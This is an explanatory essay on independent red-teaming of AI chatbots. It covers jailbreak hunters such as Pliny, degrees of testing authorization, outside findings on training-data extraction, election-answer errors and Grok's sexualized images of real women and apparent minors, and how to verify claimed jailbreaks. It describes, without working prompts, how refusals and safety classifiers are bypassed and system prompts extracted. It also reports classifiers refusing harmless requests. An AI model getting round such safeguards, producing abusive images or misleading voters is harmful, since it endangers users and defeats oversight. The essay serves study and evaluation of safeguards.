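# Independent red-teamers and jailbreak hunters: what unauthorized testing of AI systems contributes, and how to channel it

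## Who tests AI systems without being asked

Many of the people who test AI systems for dangerous or unlawful behavior do not work for the companies that build them. An independent tester is a person or group that probes an AI system without being employed, contracted or invited by its developer. Some are academics or journalists, some work for nonprofit groups, and many are hobbyists with a chatbot account. They mostly test products that are already on sale, and mostly without authorization, which here means the developer's permission to test, given in a contract, the rules of a program or a published policy.

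Much of this work is red-teaming, which means deliberately trying to make a system fail or cause harm to find its weaknesses. In computer security, where the term comes from, a red team has authorization to attack an organization the way an enemy would. AI researchers use the term more loosely, as Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues explained in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024). They apply it to a wider set of flaws than security holes, and to testers who may or may not have the company's consent. Uninvited red-teaming is common in AI, although the older meaning of the term almost rules it out.

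### Refusals, classifiers and jailbreaks

Developers protect a chatbot in two main ways. They train the model to refuse certain requests, and some also add a safety classifier, a separate AI system that checks requests or outputs and blocks those it flags as dangerous. A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model that gets past its safeguards.

In a harmless example from October 2026, a hobbyist posting as dusoft (2026) asked the customer-support chatbot of Bright Data, a web-scraping company, to write a story. The chatbot replied that it could help only with the company's services. dusoft reworded the request to sound like company business, got a pirate story, and declared the chatbot "(kind of) jail broken". If the first refusal came from the chatbot's own model, Bright Data could add a classifier that checks every reply before the customer sees it and blocks anything that is not customer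 support. The reworded request might still get the chatbot to write the story, but the classifier would probably block it.

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, uses classifiers mainly to block requests for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It trains them on artificial examples generated from written rules about what to allow (college chemistry homework) and what to block (making the most tightly controlled chemicals). According to Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, from January 2026, the first version cut the success rate of jailbreak attempts from 86% to 4.4%. It also required 23.7% more computing and raised the refusal rate for harmless requests by 0.38 percentage points. In the newer version, a lightweight check of the model's internal activity screens every exchange and passes suspicious ones to a stronger classifier. This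 version requires about 1% more computing than using no classifiers, and it refused 0.05% of harmless requests in a month of real traffic. Red-teamers made 198,000 attempts on it over more than 1,700 hours and found one high-risk vulnerability. Anthropic produced these figures about its own product under conditions it set. Outsiders have trouble checking such figures, which is partly why independent testers exist.

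An outsider usually cannot see which safeguard produced a refusal. According to Longpre and colleagues, a filter may have caught the request, the model may have declined it, or the user interface may have cut the answer short. For the same reason, someone who talks a model out of a trained refusal may not realize that they never got past the classifier behind it, and may sincerely overstate what they broke.

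Anthropic has written that some jailbreaks unblock only minor undesirable behavior while others unblock a wide range of harmful outputs, and that the field has no agreed way to describe the difference. The pirate story is at the trivial end. A universal jailbreak is at the other end because it unblocks a wide range of harmful behavior. United Nations University's *From Catching Bad Words to Understanding Bad Intent* compares a universal jailbreak to a master key, and a narrower one to a lockpick that works on one lock.

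Stricter safeguards can block ordinary users' harmless requests, and some people jailbreak models to get answers to them. SecurityBrief UK reported that Anthropic gave Fable 5, one of its 2026 models, a wider "safety margin" than earlier models had, so its classifiers can block a harmless request if it isn't clearly safe.

### The kinds of tester

Public jailbreak hunters work quickly, by hand and in the open. Their community formed around ChatGPT. In early 2023, Alex Albert set up Jailbreak Chat, a website that collected prompts from Reddit and other forums and let visitors vote on how well they worked. "It's kind of like a video game," Albert told Fortune (2023), comparing a successful prompt to unlocking the next level. Jailbreakers post mainly for each other and can try a new prompt within minutes. The developer sees it at the same time as everyone else, including people with bad intentions.

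Hobbyists like dusoft use much the same method but are less persistent. They notice something odd, push on it, and post the result as a joke or a complaint. There is no firm line between hobbyists and hunters, and hobbyists become hunters as their skills improve.

Academics want to know how general a weakness is, which takes many trials across many requests. Wharton's Generative AI Labs studied whether the persuasion tactics that influence people also influence AI models, and Penn Today's *How basic persuasion can bypass AI safeguards* reports that many of them may. Academics write for other researchers and are rewarded for publishing, which creates pressure to publish first. Longpre (2024), in a talk also titled *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation & Red Teaming*, said academics had told him they want to post a finding on Twitter before someone else does. Reporting a flaw is harder when it affects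 several companies' models, because the finder may have to find the email address of the right person at each company.

Access also shapes what academics study. Longpre and colleagues report that in early 2024 most of this research focused on Meta's Llama models and OpenAI's models. Researchers could download Llama models and attack them on their own machines, where no company could close their account. OpenAI's models were capable and popular, and the company was often lax about enforcing its rules. Some researchers also kept to milder subjects, such as text instead of images, because they did not know how a company would react. Longpre's team drew this informal evidence from conversations with colleagues and notes that it would leave out anyone who avoided the work entirely out of fear.

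Journalists and artists need fewer trials because a few clear examples can make a story. The artist Reid Southen and the writer Gary Marcus showed that the image generator Midjourney had what they called a "visual plagiarism problem". Readers could understand the problem without a success rate, but without one it is hard to say how often an ordinary user would encounter it.

Nonprofit investigators tend to start from a group of people who might get hurt or a law that a product might break, and they write for regulators and legislators. They say they work outside the companies to stay independent. Around the British government's AI Safety Summit in 2023, the Ada Lovelace Institute (a London research body) and about a dozen other civil society groups argued that companies must not "assign and mark their own homework".

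Developers arrange some outside tests themselves. They hire contractors and invite specialists to attack a model before release, and government bodies such as Britain's AI Security Institute test models by agreement with the companies. These evaluators can get an unreleased model, technical help and more access than a customer has, but the company largely decides who takes part and what they may examine. Security researchers in general get less access. In July 2026, for example, Quartz (2026) reported that Anthropic had promised designated government partners expanded early access to its more capable future models. Other security researchers got a page on the bug-reporting platform HackerOne where they could submit possible cybersecurity jailbreaks of a model already released.

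Independent testers are in the opposite position. They test the product after release, with the same access as the public and no access to its internals. They have no obligation to the company to keep quiet about what they find, but they also have no assurance about how the company will treat them.

### Pliny the Liberator

The best-known jailbreak hunter uses a pseudonym, formerly Pliny the Prompter. Most public information about Pliny's aims comes from Pliny, so it deserves some caution.

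OpenAI presented GPT-4o at about 10:30 a.m. Pacific time on May 13, 2024. At 2:29 that afternoon, Pliny posted a prompt on X that got past GPT-4o's restrictions, according to VentureBeat's *An interview with the most prolific jailbreaker of ChatGPT*. The results were modest: explicit song lyrics and attempted diagnoses from X-ray images. Other jailbreaks by Pliny had gotten leading models to give instructions for making methamphetamine.

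When asked about motive, Pliny first said, "I intensely dislike when I'm told I can't do something," and then gave two aims that are hard to reconcile. One is to find harmful vulnerabilities so that companies can patch them. The other is to convince people that guardrails are "relatively fruitless endeavors" and that developers would do better to remove them. A company can use help with the first aim but is unlikely to accept the second, and a post that serves one may undermine the other.

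Pliny told VentureBeat that public red-teaming was "a public service", that staff at AI companies had been impressed, and that providers had issued warnings but never a ban. Pliny also said that, as far as they knew, no company had ever fully patched one of their jailbreaks. VentureBeat wrote that OpenAI had patched the GPT-4o prompt, but Pliny said that a few retries or a couple of changed words usually get a prompt working again after it stops. If so, the red-teaming did less for safety than "public service" implies. It may have taught companies what kind of attack to expect, but it left the specific vulnerabilities open and publicly known.

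According to *Jailbreaking AGI*, a Latent Space podcast interview, by December 2025 Pliny had gone from posting alone to helping lead BT6, a collective of 28 hackers, with a collaborator, John V. BT6 vets its members for skill and integrity, and the interview also describes an online community of 40,000 members. BT6 declines work if it cannot publish the resulting data. Pliny chose not to enter a $30,000 Anthropic challenge partly for that reason and partly because of complaints about software bugs and changing rules. In June 2026, Pliny claimed in a post to have jailbroken Fable 5, but Anthropic told SecurityWeek that the post did not show a jailbreak.

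Pliny also does some testing by invitation. In the 2024 interview, Pliny mentioned earning money from contract work, "including some red teaming". Since the same person may test with permission for a client and without it on X, "unauthorized" is more useful as a description of a particular test than of a tester.

### Degrees of authorization

Most testers encounter two sets of rules: a product's terms of service, which are the legal conditions every user accepts, and its usage policy, which lists forbidden uses. Breaking the usage policy also breaks the terms, and the company may respond by closing the account or going to court. A bug bounty program pays outsiders to report flaws within a stated scope. Using the terms of service and bug bounties, we can distinguish five degrees of authorization.

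| Degree | What the tester can point to | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Contract | A signed agreement with the developer or client | Pliny's paid red-teaming |
| Bounty scope | The program's published rules | Participants in an Anthropic bounty trying to get answers to ten set questions |
| Ordinary use | The terms every customer accepts | dusoft's pirate story, assuming Bright Data's terms do not forbid it |
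| Breach of terms | No permission for the act, though the account is the tester's own | Pliny's public jailbreak of GPT-4o |
| Intrusion | No permission to be in the system at all | An invented case: a tester uses a stolen password to read other customers' chats |

The word "unauthorized" can cover anything in the last two rows, and people sometimes stretch it to the third row. Getting a rude song out of one's own chatbot account and reading a stranger's medical questions are both unauthorized but otherwise have almost nothing in common.

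A bounty authorizes only the testing within its scope. In the program described in Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers*, 183 active participants could use any jailbreaking technique on one Claude model behind a prototype classifier. Anthropic counted a universal jailbreak only if the model answered all ten forbidden questions in detail. The program's permission would not have covered a participant who asked the same questions on the public version of Claude. Bounties can also give researchers access that others don't have. Anthropic's *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program* invited researchers to attack classifiers that the company had not yet deployed publicly.

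The line between ordinary use and a breach of policy is hard to find. Longpre and colleagues found that developers often claimed in their documents to support independent research without stating when red-teaming would violate the usage policy. Midjourney repeatedly suspended Southen's account during the plagiarism research, without warning or justification. The rules on jailbreaks were clearer and stricter. According to *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (2025), a brief from Stanford's institute for human-centered AI (HAI), company policies did not let researchers jailbreak ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini even to assess threats to US national security. On that reading, a large part of the academic literature on jailbreaks belongs in the fourth row, with Pliny.

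Companies have also contested the line between breach and intrusion, though it looks firmer. When The New York Times sued OpenAI over copyright, OpenAI tried to get the case dismissed by alleging that the newspaper's research into its model amounted to hacking. Prompting a product through its public interface, even in ways the owner forbids, belongs in the fourth row of the table (breach), but a company defending a lawsuit has a reason to place it in the fifth (intrusion).

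Good-faith research is testing done to find and fix flaws, in a way designed to avoid harm. It can fall in any of the five rows, so a test's row doesn't settle whether the test was a good idea. The US Department of Justice's 2022 definition covers security flaws, and Longpre and colleagues extend it to any behavior that a company's usage policy normally disallows. A contractor can be careless with a dangerous result, while a researcher who clearly breaches the terms can report the flaw privately, wait for a fix and hurt nobody. Permission is some evidence of care, since a contract or bounty usually comes with rules about handling what the tester finds, but it is also evidence that the company was comfortable with the question being tested.

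It remains unclear when uninvited testing makes AI safer and who should decide. The developer knows the system best and has the most to lose from an embarrassing result. Governments can protect or punish testers, but they depend on the companies for much of what they know. Testers like Pliny have so far mostly decided for themselves, and the people who would be harmed if a published jailbreak helped someone build a weapon have had no say.

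## What outside testers find that developers miss

A developer's own testers know how the company trained the model, can attack it before release with its safeguards on or off, and can find out what real users ask. These are big advantages over outsiders, but they help much less with a flaw that nobody at the company thought to look for.

The usual argument for outside testers starts with scale. A general-purpose chatbot accepts any request in any language, so an internal team can try only a tiny share of what users will eventually type, and it chooses that share based on what its members know and what the company worries about. Longpre (2025), in *In-House Evaluation is Not Enough*, estimated that about a billion people use these systems, in dozens of languages, and doubted that internal teams have a fluent speaker of each. Some users are doctors or lawyers, who would notice errors that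 an engineer would miss. After release, people use the product in unplanned ways and the company keeps changing the model, so earlier test results go out of date. Outsiders also have no launch to protect, whereas an employee who finds a serious flaw may delay one that colleagues have spent months on.

Longpre wants outside testing to complement in-house and contracted testing, not replace it. Every step of the argument is plausible, but some steps have much better evidence than others.

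### ChatGPT's training data

In 2023, outside researchers Milad Nasr, Nicholas Carlini and colleagues found an odd kind of prompt that made ChatGPT drop its usual chatbot manner and reproduce text it had memorized in training, including strangers' contact details. To check that ChatGPT wasn't making the text up, they searched a huge collection of web text for long word-for-word matches. About $200 worth of queries produced more than 10,000 distinct matches. They told OpenAI privately at the end of August and published *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models* 90 days later, in November. OpenAI blocked the prompt around the time of publication, though the researchers pointed out that this doesn't remove the memorized text from the model.

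This is good evidence that testers' expertise matters, but weak evidence that having more testers helps. About 100 million people were using ChatGPT every week, and as far as the researchers could tell, none of them had noticed the problem. Finding it took specialists in memorization, who suspected that the standard test understated how much ChatGPT had memorized. The case also suggests that outside testers can have a commercial stake, since several of the researchers worked at Google DeepMind, one of OpenAI's main competitors.

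### Voting answers before the 2026 midterms

In the spring and early summer of 2026, Anthropic and an outside group both tested Claude Sonnet 4.6 on questions about US elections, so their results can be compared more directly than usual.

According to Anthropic's *An update on our election safeguards* (2026), the company tested Sonnet 4.6 on 600 prompts, half of them harmful (such as requests for election misinformation) and half legitimate. The model responded appropriately 99.8% of the time, by declining harmful requests or helping with legitimate ones. Anthropic also tested whether the model searched the web when asked about the midterms, since its training data would be out of date, and it did so 95% of the time.

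Researchers at the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, a nonprofit that studies extremism and disinformation, rated only 64% of Sonnet 4.6's English answers to voters' questions as accurate and complete (de la Fuente, Read and Benzoni, *Chatbots and the Ballot Box*, 2026).

The two results are compatible because Anthropic measured whether the model followed its policy and whether it looked things up, while ISD measured whether a voter could safely act on the answer. A model can follow every rule, search the web and still give the wrong deadline. Anthropic may have measured accuracy too, but its post gives no accuracy score for voting answers. In this case the outsiders contributed by asking a different question, and I expect that to be more common than outsiders doing the same test better.

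To answer that different question, ISD's researchers consulted current and former election officials, wrote 15 voter questions for each of ten states, and compiled full answers from official sources before grading anything. They put the questions to six companies' default models in June 2026, in English and Spanish, and seven analysts graded the answers with help from an AI system. Across all six models, 71% of the English answers were accurate and complete, 16% were incomplete or unclear, and 12% were outdated or wrong.

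Some of the errors would be hard to catch without local knowledge. Arizona lets voters fix a mail ballot whose signature doesn't match the one on file. The deadline used to be five business days after Election Day, but for 2026 it was five calendar days. Every model except Google's Gemini gave the old rule. A voter who relied on it would have thought the deadline was Tuesday, November 10, when it was Sunday, November 8. Election officials had helped outsiders find such errors before. Nevada's secretary of state was one of the testers in a 2024 test in which, PBS reported, four of five chatbots wrongly said that Nevada voters could not register in the weeks before Election Day.

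Outsiders can also test competing products side by side, an advantage that Longpre's argument leaves out. In the Arizona case, five of six models gave the same outdated answer. A company testing only its own model would have seen one wrong answer, but the shared error suggested that the likely cause was the information available online, so ISD advised election officials to clear old pages off their websites.

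Language mattered too, though not quite in the way Longpre suggested. The share of accurate and complete answers fell from 71% in English to 55% in Spanish, and in Minnesota it fell from 77% to 50%. Most of the drop came from answers that were accurate but left out a deadline or an exception. AI companies surely employ Spanish speakers, so a shortage of them is an unlikely explanation. To find the gap, someone had to compare the English and Spanish answers and check both for omissions.

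ISD's numbers have limits, most of which its researchers acknowledge. They asked each question only once, although a chatbot can answer the same question differently the next time. They chose states with recent rule changes or a history of controversy, so the national error rate is probably lower. They also tested five of the six models through an API, the interface developers use to build a model into their own software, instead of the websites and apps voters use.

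### The dispute over the developer interface

In a test closer to the election, the main dispute was over the API. Innovating for the Public Good (IFPG), a nonprofit, had the firm Dewey Square Group put real voter questions to seven chatbots and AI search tools. The day before the vote, McQue (2026) covered the results for NPR in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters*.

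In October, 13.9% of the answers on voting logistics were wrong or outdated, according to Bot Mutiny's summary of the NPR story, *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026). In 5.9% of answers, the errors could have misled a voter, for example into missing a deadline. Claude's answers were wrong or outdated one time in three, Microsoft Copilot's one time in four and ChatGPT's one time in ten. If every product got the same number of questions, the other four had an average error rate of about 7%. In one answer, Claude gave registration deadlines for a Michigan congressional district that were later than the real ones.

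Anthropic's spokesperson objected that IFPG had done part of its research through the API, so some of Claude's safeguards may not have been active. IFPG replied that it had separately tested Claude through the API and on the web and got comparable answers.

The objection is reasonable in principle. On Claude.ai, Anthropic adds its own standing instructions to each conversation and shows people who ask about voting a banner that links to TurboVote, a nonpartisan information service. The banner wouldn't correct a wrong date, but it would give the voter an easy way to check it. IFPG's reply is about the answers themselves, and if it is right, the error rate on the website was about as bad. But IFPG made the comparison internally, so readers can't verify it, just as they can't verify Anthropic's in-house results. Anthropic could settle the matter by running IFPG's questions on Claude.ai and publishing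 the answers.

Proof News' *Leading AI Companies OpenAI and Anthropic Are Not Keeping Their Election Promises* reports that Meta and Google objected after the 2024 test, saying that the consumer versions of their chatbots would better reflect their work on voting information. Anthropic said that its election safeguards would reach its own chatbot first and that it hoped to improve the API version later. Other companies build products on these APIs, so a high error rate there is a problem for those products' users, even if the developer's own website does better.

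ISD and IFPG agree on which products did worse, and their figures are similar. In ISD's English test, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 fell short on 11% of answers and Sonnet 4.6 on 36%, compared with IFPG's one in ten and one in three. But ISD counted incomplete answers as failures, and both groups relied at least partly on APIs, so the agreement doesn't resolve Anthropic's objection.

Other outside tests produced very different figures. Forum AI asked four chatbots more than 3,100 questions on news topics and found a factual error in nearly 36% of the answers about elections, according to Bloomberg's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026). In the AI Democracy Projects test (2024), election officials and other experts rated half of the answers inaccurate.

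| Test | When | What counted as a failure | Share of answers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI Democracy Projects | Early 2024 | Inaccurate, in the judgment of officials and experts | About half |
| Forum AI | Published May 2026 | At least one factual error | Nearly 36% |
| ISD, English answers | June 2026 | Incomplete, unclear, outdated or wrong | 29% |
| ISD, the same answers | June 2026 | Outdated or wrong only | 12% |
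| IFPG | October 2026 | Outdated or wrong | 13.9% |

Much of the spread comes from different definitions of failure. ISD's figure falls by more than half when incomplete answers no longer count as failures, which brings it close to IFPG's.

NPR also ran its own small test, asking five chatbots whom to vote for in New York races. All five declined at first, but after two or three prompts, all but Gemini gave lists of candidates to some of the invented voters. OpenAI complained that the experiment was designed to get a particular response and didn't represent how most voters use ChatGPT. Anthropic had data on that point that no outsider could have collected. Its *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) analyzed 250,000 conversations from one week and found that about 0.01% of US conversations included requests for whom or what to vote for, while about 0.51% concerned elections or voting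 at all. *Looking back on the 2026 midterms* (2026) reports that the share concerning elections or voting passed 5% on Election Day. Outsiders can measure how often an answer is wrong, but estimating harm also requires knowing how many people asked the question, which only the company knows.

Anthropic updated Claude's default instructions on Claude.ai to improve its responses to requests for voting advice, and Microsoft said it had improved Copilot's election answers. In mid-October, Twin Cities News Talk's *Anthropic To Add Voter Data To Claude AI Before Midterms* (2026) reported that Anthropic would also give Claude state-by-state voting information from Democracy Works, the organization behind TurboVote. The outside tests probably don't account for all of these changes, since Anthropic had already announced the TurboVote banner in April, before ISD collected any answers.

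### Grok's images

The investigations of Grok in early 2026 tested the idea that flaws appear once the public gets hold of a product. Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, has an account on X. In late December 2025, users began asking that account to alter photos of real women and children, for example by removing their clothes or putting them in bikinis, and Grok posted the results publicly. The investigators didn't need a jailbreak because they could collect and count what Grok had posted.

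In *Grok Unleashed*, a report for the nonprofit AI Forensics, Bouchaud (2026) examined 20,000 images from the week after Christmas and found people in minimal attire in 53% of them. Of those people, 81% appeared to be women. Bloomberg's *Musk’s Grok AI Generated Thousands of Undressed Images Per Hour* (2026) reported that deepfake researcher Genevieve Oh counted about 6,700 sexually suggestive or "nudifying" images an hour over one day.

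The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a British nonprofit, estimated that Grok generated about 3 million sexualized images over 11 days. It drew a random sample of 20,000 from the 4.6 million images Grok generated in that time, and an AI-assisted analysis classed 12,995 of them, or 65%, as sexualized, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*. With a sample that large, chance would shift the total by only about 30,000 either way, so the main uncertainty is whether the analysis labelled the images correctly. The estimate of 23,000 sexualized images of children, which Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* also reported, is less certain because it implies only about 100 such images in the sample, and chance could move it by about a fifth. *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*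 (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026) gives a separate New York Times estimate of at least 1.8 million sexualized images of women.

xAI could hardly have missed this flaw, since the images were public on its sister platform and the company could have counted them more easily than anyone else. Outsiders supplied the numbers, which showed the size of a problem previously known through a stream of upsetting examples.

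Outside testers also checked whether the fix worked. X restricted the feature on January 14. AI Forensics' follow-up, *AI-Generated Image Abuse* (2026), found that the share of images showing people in minimal attire had dropped from about half to below 10% by then. But Grok's own website and app would still produce far more explicit images, including full nudity. On January 19 the group was still finding images of people who appeared to be minors, and it passed them to French regulators. According to IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge*, researchers told WIRED months later that the new filters seemed to have reduced the undressing of real people, although Grok was still hosting sexualized deepfakes of famous women. The counts came out during heavy press coverage, so their effect on xAI's decisions can't be separated from the effect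 of the coverage.

Retesting a product matters even when nobody has promised a fix, because old results can badly understate a problem. NewsGuard, a company that sells reliability ratings of news sites, found that ten leading chatbots repeated false claims in 35% of its news tests in August 2025, up from 18% a year earlier, according to The Next Web's *ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok are not ready to brief American voters* (2026). More frequent testing is possible but takes a lot of work. Fortune (2025) reported that during the 2024 campaign, Sarah Cen and colleagues put 12,000 election questions to a dozen models almost daily and collected more than 16 million answers.

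Developers could do all of this themselves for less money. Models change after release, which is a good reason to keep testing them, but it is a reason to use outsiders only if the company won't repeat its tests or won't publish results that got worse.

### How much outsiders add

None of these investigations measured how many flaws outsiders found that the company didn't already know about. That would require the company's internal list of known flaws, which companies rarely publish. Without that list, readers can't tell whether the developer already knew about a flaw that an outsider made public.

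If a company did share its list, comparing it with the outsiders' list would show how much they added and suggest how many flaws exist in total. Suppose its staff had found 40 flaws and outsiders, working separately, had found 25, with five on both lists. The outsiders would have added 20. The staff would have caught five of the outsiders' 25, or a fifth. If they had caught the same share of all flaws, the total would be about 200. Biologists estimate animal populations this way, by marking the animals in one catch and counting how many turn up in the next. The method assumes that both groups look in the same places. If outsiders look elsewhere, as they did with voting answers, the overlap shrinks and the estimated total comes out too high. That wouldn't change the count of 20 added flaws, which matters most here.

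Until someone does this, the evidence consists mostly of well-known cases, which are a skewed sample. Flaws that staff find and fix before release usually get no news coverage, and neither do outside tests that find nothing wrong. Good results are sometimes reported. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (August 2026) reported that chatbots correctly debunked false narratives about three-quarters of the time. The models ISD tested refuted 91% of the misleading claims in its English prompts, but that finding is less likely to be quoted than the wrong deadlines.

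Outsiders' incentives add to the skew. Most have no product to sell, but nonprofits need funders and reporters need stories, and a bad result helps with both. Companies have the opposite incentive, though they do publish some imperfect scores. Anthropic reported in April that Sonnet 4.6 had responded appropriately in 90% of simulated influence operations (coordinated attempts to manipulate public opinion).

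Other gaps in the record make outsiders look less useful than they are. When a tester reports a flaw privately and the company quietly fixes it, the public may never hear about either. Longpre and Appel write in *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* that many researchers don't report what they find, or tell only one of the affected companies, because they lack legal protection and there is no system for passing reports on. A flaw in one model often exists in similar models, so telling only one company can leave the others exposed.

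## Checking whether a claimed jailbreak is real

Most public claims of a jailbreak come with a screenshot of an AI model answering a question it should have refused. The screenshot alone doesn't show whether that model wrote the text, whether the answer is correct, or whether the same prompt would work again. The tester may also have tried hundreds of times and posted the one attempt that worked. In June 2026, Pliny and Anthropic argued publicly about whether Pliny had jailbroken Claude Fable 5, and people outside the company could check very little of what either side said.

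### Pliny's claim against Fable 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 in the second week of June, with restrictions in areas such as cybersecurity and biology. When a request in one of those areas sets off the safeguards, a less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8, takes over. Anthropic said that extensive red-teaming by its own staff and outsiders had made sure that nobody could easily jailbreak Fable 5.

Shortly after the launch, Pliny announced on X that they had "liberated" Fable 5. According to SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak*, Pliny claimed to have gotten useful information on cybersecurity, chemistry, psychological manipulation and explosives, and posted several screenshots in support. Pliny also released a file they described as the model's system prompt, the instructions a company gives a model before a conversation starts.

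Anthropic's spokesperson rejected the claim, telling SecurityWeek that a true jailbreak has to bypass the core safeguards and give meaningful help with something like building a bioweapon or carrying out a sophisticated cyberattack. The spokesperson said Pliny had only coaxed the model into continuing after it declined in conversation, a weakness of nearly all large language models, and had not disabled the separate classifiers. Anthropic also reviewed the examples and said that Fable 5 had not produced some of the outputs and that the rest contained only general information from public sources. It said a wider review of recent usage had found no evidence that anyone had gotten genuinely dangerous content past the safeguards.

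Part of this dispute is over what "jailbreak" means. If getting past a trained refusal counts as a jailbreak, Pliny may well have found a real but minor one. Anthropic partly concedes this in its reply, which describes Pliny's approach as getting the model to continue despite its refusals. But the company's definition also requires serious harm, so a claim to have found a minor jailbreak counts as false. Daily Security Review's *Anthropic Disputes Jailbreak Claim Against Claude Fable 5* describes this as a disagreement that recurs with every major model release.

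The rest of the reply concerns a question of fact, and Anthropic had a strong interest in the answer. It had just told customers that the model was hard to jailbreak. On June 12, in a separate episode, the US government barred foreign nationals from using Fable 5. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* said the company understood the reason to be a reported way of bypassing the model. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality, so it shut the model off for everyone. If the company accepted a jailbreak as real, it could therefore lose a product. Pliny had an interest too, since their reputation depends on breaking new models quickly. Both interests are reasons to want independent evidence, though neither shows that anyone said anything false.

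### Which model wrote the answer

A screenshot can come from a different product, or from the right product after it has switched models. The switch is easy to miss with Fable 5, because its fallback may send a question about explosives to Opus 4.8. Anthropic's statement, as SecurityWeek reported it, does not identify the model behind the disputed outputs, but Opus 4.8 is the obvious candidate. If Opus 4.8 did produce them, some of Pliny's screenshots are evidence that the safeguard worked, because it kept the stronger model from answering.

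Anthropic could look this up in its logs, but readers had neither the logs nor the full conversations. Daily Security Review noted that neither side had fully disclosed its technical case at the time. Pliny could have helped by giving a neutral person the complete, timestamped conversations. Anthropic could have listed the screenshots it thought came from another model without revealing anything about how to attack Fable 5.

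The alleged system prompt is also hard to judge. VPN Central's *Anthropic Disputes Claude Fable 5 Jailbreak Claims After Pliny Posts Alleged Bypass* reported that Anthropic had not publicly confirmed the file as genuine or complete. A model asked for its instructions can make up plausible ones, so to check them, several people usually extract the text in separate conversations and compare the results word for word. Long identical passages are unlikely to be made up. But even a genuine system prompt would show only that the model had revealed its instructions, which is a much smaller failure than helping someone with explosives.

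Evidence of this kind had misled people before. In February 2025, Anthropic opened a public test of its classifiers, challenging red-teamers to beat all eight levels of questions about chemical weapons with one jailbreak. VentureBeat reported that a bug in the interface let participants, including Pliny, advance without jailbreaking the model. Even an authentic screenshot of the progress screen would not have proved a jailbreak.

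### Whether it works again

The same prompt can fail one day and work the next, because chatbots vary their answers and companies change their products. The Batch's *Claude's Benchmark Problems* pointed out that Anthropic can retune Fable 5's classifiers at any time, so any outside score measures a system that may change. If a published jailbreak fails when someone else tries it, the original claim may have been false, the company may have fixed the flaw, or the second person may have been unlucky.

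A failed attempt to reproduce a jailbreak is stronger evidence against it the more often the method is supposed to work. Suppose a tester says that a prompt succeeds half the time. If a checker tries it 20 times and it fails every time, the claim is all but refuted, because that would happen by chance only about once in a million checks. But if the tester says the prompt succeeds 0.5% of the time, 20 failures in a row would happen in about 90% of checks. A claim without a success rate is therefore almost impossible to refute.

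SecurityWeek doesn't mention anyone independently repeating Pliny's result, and outsiders had only a few days to try before Anthropic disabled Fable 5 for all customers on June 12. Anthropic restored access on July 1, according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). A test in July could have shown how the restored model behaved, but its classifiers may have had different settings by then.

### Which safeguard failed

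Anthropic's strongest technical point was that Fable 5's classifiers stay on even when a user talks the model out of a refusal. This describes the system correctly, but it doesn't show what happened in a particular conversation. If Fable 5 wrote a passage about explosives and it reached Pliny's screen, either the classifier correctly allowed a harmless passage or it failed to block a harmful one. An outside observer can't tell which without judging the passage itself, so the argument about classifiers depends on Anthropic's other argument, that the information was general and public.

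Getting past a classifier also doesn't necessarily mean obtaining harmful content. Fable 5's classifiers have a wide safety margin and block some harmless requests, so a tester could defeat one and obtain something that Anthropic would have preferred to allow.

Companies' own claims need the same close reading. The programmer Simon Willison noted in June that Anthropic was still saying nobody had found a universal jailbreak against Claude Mythos, the model family to which Fable 5 belongs. That statement can be true even if testers have found dozens of narrow jailbreaks. Jan Leike of Anthropic drew this distinction during the 2025 test, saying that someone had broken through all eight levels but that nobody had yet found a universal jailbreak (The Decoder, 2025). Passing every level with a different prompt for each is a real achievement, but a universal jailbreak has to pass them all with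 a single prompt.

### Whether the answer is any good

An answer can come from the right model, get past every safeguard and still be useless. This is hard to measure directly because few people can tell good weapons instructions from bad ones, and nobody should publish the comparison. Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Jailbreak Tax*, avoided the problem by using harmless questions with known answers. They made models refuse mathematics and biology questions, applied eight known jailbreaks, and checked whether the answers were still correct.

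They produced the refusals with a standing instruction, with extra training, and by rewording school arithmetic problems to be about bombs. The bomb wording triggers a model's real safety training, but the problem is still ordinary arithmetic. Since strange wording might itself confuse a model, they also wrote versions about unicorns and other unexpected but innocent things, and kept a bomb question only if the model could solve the innocent version.

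Their measure, the jailbreak tax, is the share of a model's normal accuracy that a jailbreak destroys:

jailbreak tax = (normal accuracy − accuracy when jailbroken) / normal accuracy

If a model normally gets 90% of questions right and a jailbroken one gets 45%, the tax is 50%. Only questions the jailbroken model answered count, so refusals don't raise the tax. The tax reached 92% for one attack on mathematics questions, while other attacks barely reduced accuracy, even though the attacks often got past refusals about equally well. A high success rate at getting answers is therefore poor evidence that the answers are useful. The experiment used Llama 3.1 models and Claude 3.5 Haiku, which are old by 2026 standards, and the exact figures may not apply to newer models.

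*Validity-Aware Jailbreak Evaluation for Large Language Models* (Wu, Wadhwa and colleagues, 2026) re-examines answers that earlier benchmarks counted as successful jailbreaks. Its system splits each answer into steps, checks each step against web sources, and then checks that the steps are in a workable order. On three of four public benchmarks, the system reclassified between 22.1% and 51.0% of the sampled successes as invalid, meaning that by this stricter standard they would not have worked as instructions.

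A jailbreak that produces faulty instructions can still be a real finding for some purposes. A model that tries to help with a bomb and gets the chemistry wrong has still failed to refuse, and a more capable successor might get the chemistry right. Wu and colleagues present their check as a supplement to tests of refusal. A tester needs less evidence to say that a model complied than to say that it gave working instructions, and should make clear in public which of the two they are claiming.

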